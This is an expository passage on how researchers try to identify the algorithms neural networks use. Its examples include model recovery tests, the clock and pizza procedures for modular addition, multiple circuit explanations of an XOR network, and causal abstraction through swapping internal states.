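The original similarities predict people's choices much less well than adjusted ones, so researchers often fit weights that rescale and mix each network's numbers. To see what this can do, imagine two networks that each describe a photograph with only two numbers, the first for being an animal and the second for being brown.

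| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 2 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| White cat | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Brown car | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

With *T* set to 2, network 1 picks the car as the odd one out 74 percent of the time and network 2 picks the cat equally often, so a single trio of photographs is enough to distinguish them easily. But doubling network 2's first number and halving its second makes it identical to network 1. If the fitting procedure allows this, no number of choices can distinguish them. Real networks don't all represent the same features, so fitting makes them more alike but not identical.

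Avitan and Golan used a model recovery test to measure how serious this problem was. They fitted 20 networks to the human choices, then used one network to simulate the participants' choices, setting *T* so that the simulated choices were about as inconsistent as the real ones. Next they fitted all 20 networks to the simulated choices from scratch, including the one that had generated them, and checked which best predicted choices about new photographs. They repeated this 30 times with each network as the source.

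With a few thousand choices to learn from, the method identified the true source less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by guessing. With 100,000 choices it was still right less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it was right less than 80 percent of the time. Adding ten more candidates lowered the best rate to about 70 percent. In this larger set, the method was right only 74 percent of the time about which of three types of training the source had received.

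Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help, so the problem was not that some had more. CLIP ResNet-50 was often wrongly picked as the best match for choices that another network had generated. The networks that most often lost to a rival on their own data tended to be those whose original similarities were far from people's, so fitting had changed them a great deal. This makes sense because such a network has to relearn all those changes from noisy choices, while a rival that started closer to human judgements has less to learn.

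Less flexible fitting made the source easier to identify but predicted people's choices less well. With the most flexible fitting, several networks came close to the best possible score on the human data, and none was significantly better than all the others. Selecting the fitting procedure with the highest score therefore makes the right network hardest to identify.

The exact recovery rates depend on which networks are in the set. The test was too easy in that the true source was always among the candidates, whereas none of these networks is a human visual system. But it was also harder than necessary because the trios of photographs were random. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing trios on which the networks disagree.

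### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can know which network produced some choices without knowing what procedure it followed. Networks trained on simple arithmetic are better for studying procedures, because researchers can work out much of what they do. A popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two procedures that networks might use. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The clock procedure then adds their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. These add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

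The pizza procedure instead finds the point midway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees. The numbers 6 and 7 also add to 1, and their midpoint is at 195 degrees, directly across the centre. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The area closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

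| Sum | Answer | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 30° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 240° | None | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 300° | None | 0 |

The last two rows show the weakness of the pizza procedure. When two numbers are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line.

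Either way, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. If the inputs are *a* and *b*, and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza score, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, is the same for every candidate answer, so it affects which one scores highest only if it is zero. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks to add modulo 59, so the numbers wrap around at 59 instead of 12. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and the factor is never zero. The networks also used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle could be closer together on another. Someone who saw only the final answers might therefore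 find no difference between the procedures.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that differed in a component called attention, which can let one input control how much another counts. This gives a network a way to multiply, which the clock procedure requires. Network B had ordinary attention, while network A had a fixed version that could not do this. The researchers ran several tests:

| Test | Network A | Network B |
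|---|---|---|
| Variation in the right answer's score among pairs equally far apart, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the score's response to small changes in each input | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91% | 100% |

The first result fits the pizza formula for network A, because its score depends mostly on how far apart the inputs are. The second test detects multiplication. In a sum, a small change to either number has the same effect. In a product such as 3 × 5, a small increase in the 3 raises the result by five times that amount, while the same increase in the 5 raises it by only three times. Zhong and colleagues also reduced network A to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then accounted for 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. They concluded that network A used the pizza procedure and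 network B the clock.

The first test used only the score the networks gave the right answer, which is a little like a person's confidence rating, and did not require looking inside them. Richer behavioural data might therefore have revealed the pizza procedure. But the researchers knew to look for an effect of distance only because they had two specific mechanisms in mind.

### One algorithm or two?

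Two years later, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that both procedures are versions of one algorithm. It resembles a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem into smaller ones. For example, we can add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock using remainders after division by 3 and by 4, because 12 is 3 × 4. Divided by 3, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 5 leaves a remainder of 1. The answer is 1, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4.

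This exact method won't work for 59, which is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximate version. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers near one another on that circle, and only the right answer is in every group.

The clock formula shows how this helps. On an ordinary clock face, the right answer scores 1, and an answer that is wrong by one hour scores nearly as much, 0.87. On a second circle, where each number is five places on from the one before, the same wrong answer scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives that answer a total of 0 and the right answer a total of 2. The highest total for any wrong answer is 1.

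McCracken and colleagues found that they could replace the neurons of many trained networks with simple waves of this kind without making the networks less accurate. As their theory predicted, the number of circles grew with the logarithm of the number at which the sums wrapped around. When the sums wrapped around at 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use circles that matched the exact method.

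The researchers compare the clock and pizza procedures to different programs for breadth-first search, which explores a network of links by visiting all the nearest points first, then their neighbours. Two such programs may store the points differently and still carry out the same algorithm.

A later study by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), examined whole groups of neurons together in trained networks downloaded from the 2023 study. In the first layer after attention, the supposed clock network held the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each design and found that those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable in how their neurons responded. They concluded that the clock procedure is possible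 in theory but does not arise naturally.

These are two different objections. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits may differ but consider the difference an implementation detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think the networks hardly differ. If they are right, Zhong and colleagues measured real differences between two networks but were wrong to infer two algorithms from them. The researchers disagree even though they had full access to both networks.

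Whether the clock and pizza procedures are different algorithms depends on how much detail we include. By Pylyshyn's standard they are different, because multiplying and averaging are different basic operations. If we describe both only as "using several circles to narrow down the answer", they are the same. If we leave out even more detail, we describe only the function, and every correct procedure counts as the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a more formal rule, which treats two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

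Psychologists face the same choice when they ask whether people search memory serially or store examples. It helps to choose a level of detail at which the difference has consequences. For example, a system with only one pizza circle would fail on opposite numbers, but one with a clock circle would not.

### More than 45,000 explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network allow only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough for a computer to check every part.

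One common approach starts by looking for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that can do the task by itself. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

The researchers then tried to label each neuron in the circuit with a simple logical operation, such as AND (both inputs are 1) or OR (at least one is). Suppose a neuron's output is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any output above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we count only outputs above 0.8. Each neuron's label also had to be consistent with the labels of the neurons that feed into it, but this still left an average of 536 ways to label a circuit, and more than 45,000 explanations across all the circuits.

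The typical number of explanations found this way rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Some of these explanations are not rivals. A network may contain two working circuits that run the same algorithm in different places, in which case both descriptions are true, although Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible. Running a circuit alone also shows that it can do the task, but not that the whole network depends on it. The labels are a more serious problem, because the AND and OR readings describe the same neuron and the same three outputs. Recording the neuron's activity more carefully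 won't help us choose between them.

The researchers suggest that having many explanations may not matter to someone who only needs to predict or control the network. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough for someone who wants to know how the network works, since two very different explanations may differ in size by a single neuron.

The problem may be less severe in some larger systems. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in real language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer but less common when it was confident.

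### The same function with different representations

Two networks can also compute the same function while representing their inputs differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom there is in a simple network with two layers of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂. For an input *x*, the hidden representation is *W*₁*x* and the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. If *Q* is any transformation that can be undone, then

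(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

so the new weights give the same output from a different hidden representation. This is essentially the trick in Anderson's proof about mental images, which translates a representation and then translates it back.

Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs. In a more realistic network that classified handwritten digits, they arranged the representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the network's classifications of the training images the same.

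Braun and colleagues found that unreliable connections may be one reason trained networks and brains so often have representations that make sense. Suppose a network has to multiply its input by 4 using two weights. It could use 2 and 2, or 0.1 and 40. If both weights drift up by 0.1, the first network multiplies by 4.41, which is fairly close, but the second multiplies by 8.02. In the simple networks they analysed, minimising the damage from such errors leaves only one possible pattern of similarities between the hidden representations, which the task determines. Requiring the networks to cope with noisy inputs or perform well on new data does not have this effect.

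Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, are hopeful that a few such constraints can narrow down the brain's algorithms. For instance, neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Their example is a version of XOR with a third input that also reveals the answer. When the third input differs a lot between the two answers, a network learns to rely on it and needs only two hidden neurons. When the difference is small, the network uses four, one for each combination of the first two inputs. It answers correctly in both cases, but inspecting its individual neurons shows which method it uses. Whittington and Dorrell show that pressure to limit activity can explain why the network switches methods.

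They admit that their general claim is "a long way from substantiated", especially for abilities such as vision, where nobody knows the algorithm. Still, this is the kind of limit on the candidates that was missing for Moore's sealed machines, because pressing their buttons could not provide it.

An orderly representation can still give a misleading picture of the computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one and a hard one that depended on the input in a complicated way. It reported both perfectly, even for new inputs. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50 percent of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5 percent. This was partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and partly because there are more ways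 to represent a hard one.

This can distort comparisons between systems. A popular method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. By this measure, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks also looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks. If brains have similar biases, a close match between a model and a brain scan may reflect only the easy part of what the brain computes.

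Lampinen and colleagues also give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The numbers inside the machine can therefore look meaningless even though the calculation is orderly.

### Swapping one internal state for another

Researchers have to change a network's internal states to find out whether it uses the information it contains. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains how researchers can use such changes to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

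Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm has three steps:

1. Work out whether the first pair matches.
2. Work out whether the second pair matches.
3. Answer "yes" if the two results agree.

To test whether an internal state holds the second result, researchers save that state while the network runs on one set of objects, then insert it while the network runs on different objects.

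| Run | First pair | Second pair | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two circles (match) | Star and square (no match) | No |
| Source of the saved state | Heart and moon (no match) | Two triangles (match) | No |
| Original with the saved state | Two circles (match) | Saved result: match | Yes |

Both ordinary runs should produce "no", but the combination should produce "yes". If all such swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is a stricter test than decoding, but researchers have far less control over the neurons in a person's brain.

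In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task and looked for the three-step algorithm. They could not find separate groups of neurons that held the two results, because the results were spread across a whole layer. But when they measured combinations of neurons' outputs, such as the sum of two, they found states that behaved as the algorithm predicted.

Swapping states does not always identify a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues used this test on just two candidate algorithms for their XOR network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

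The result also depends on how freely researchers may translate the network's states into those of the algorithm. A second procedure for the pairs task could work out whether the first pair matches, then go straight from all four objects to the final answer, without computing a separate result for the second pair. Researchers could still derive that result, because the second pair matches exactly when the first result agrees with the final answer ("match" with "yes", or "no match" with "no"). If this translation is allowed, the second procedure counts as carrying out the three-step algorithm.

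In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild conditions, including that the network can do the task. A test that allows any translation therefore cannot rule out any algorithm under those conditions, just as the LBA could not rule out any pattern of data when its speeds could follow any distribution.

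Most researchers therefore allow only linear translations, which rescale and add up the outputs of neurons. This often works, but some small networks store information in ways that no linear translation captures. So even when researchers have complete access to a network, their explanation of it depends on an auxiliary assumption about how it encodes information. *Position* (2026) points out that researchers who swap states often also assume, without saying so, that their circuit includes every relevant pathway and that the swap does not activate a normally dormant one.

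Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can carry out an algorithm in the permissive sense, but they don't think this always explains much. They want an explanation that also predicts what the network will do with new inputs. Suppose researchers get both results in the pairs task with shapes and faces, then give the network arrows pointing up or down. If the network compares pairs, the same internal states should show whether the arrows match, and swapping those states should still change the answer. A translation contrived to fit the original objects would probably fail with the arrows. Jing Huang and colleagues, using only linear translations, found that identifying such states helped predict how language models would respond to new versions of a task.
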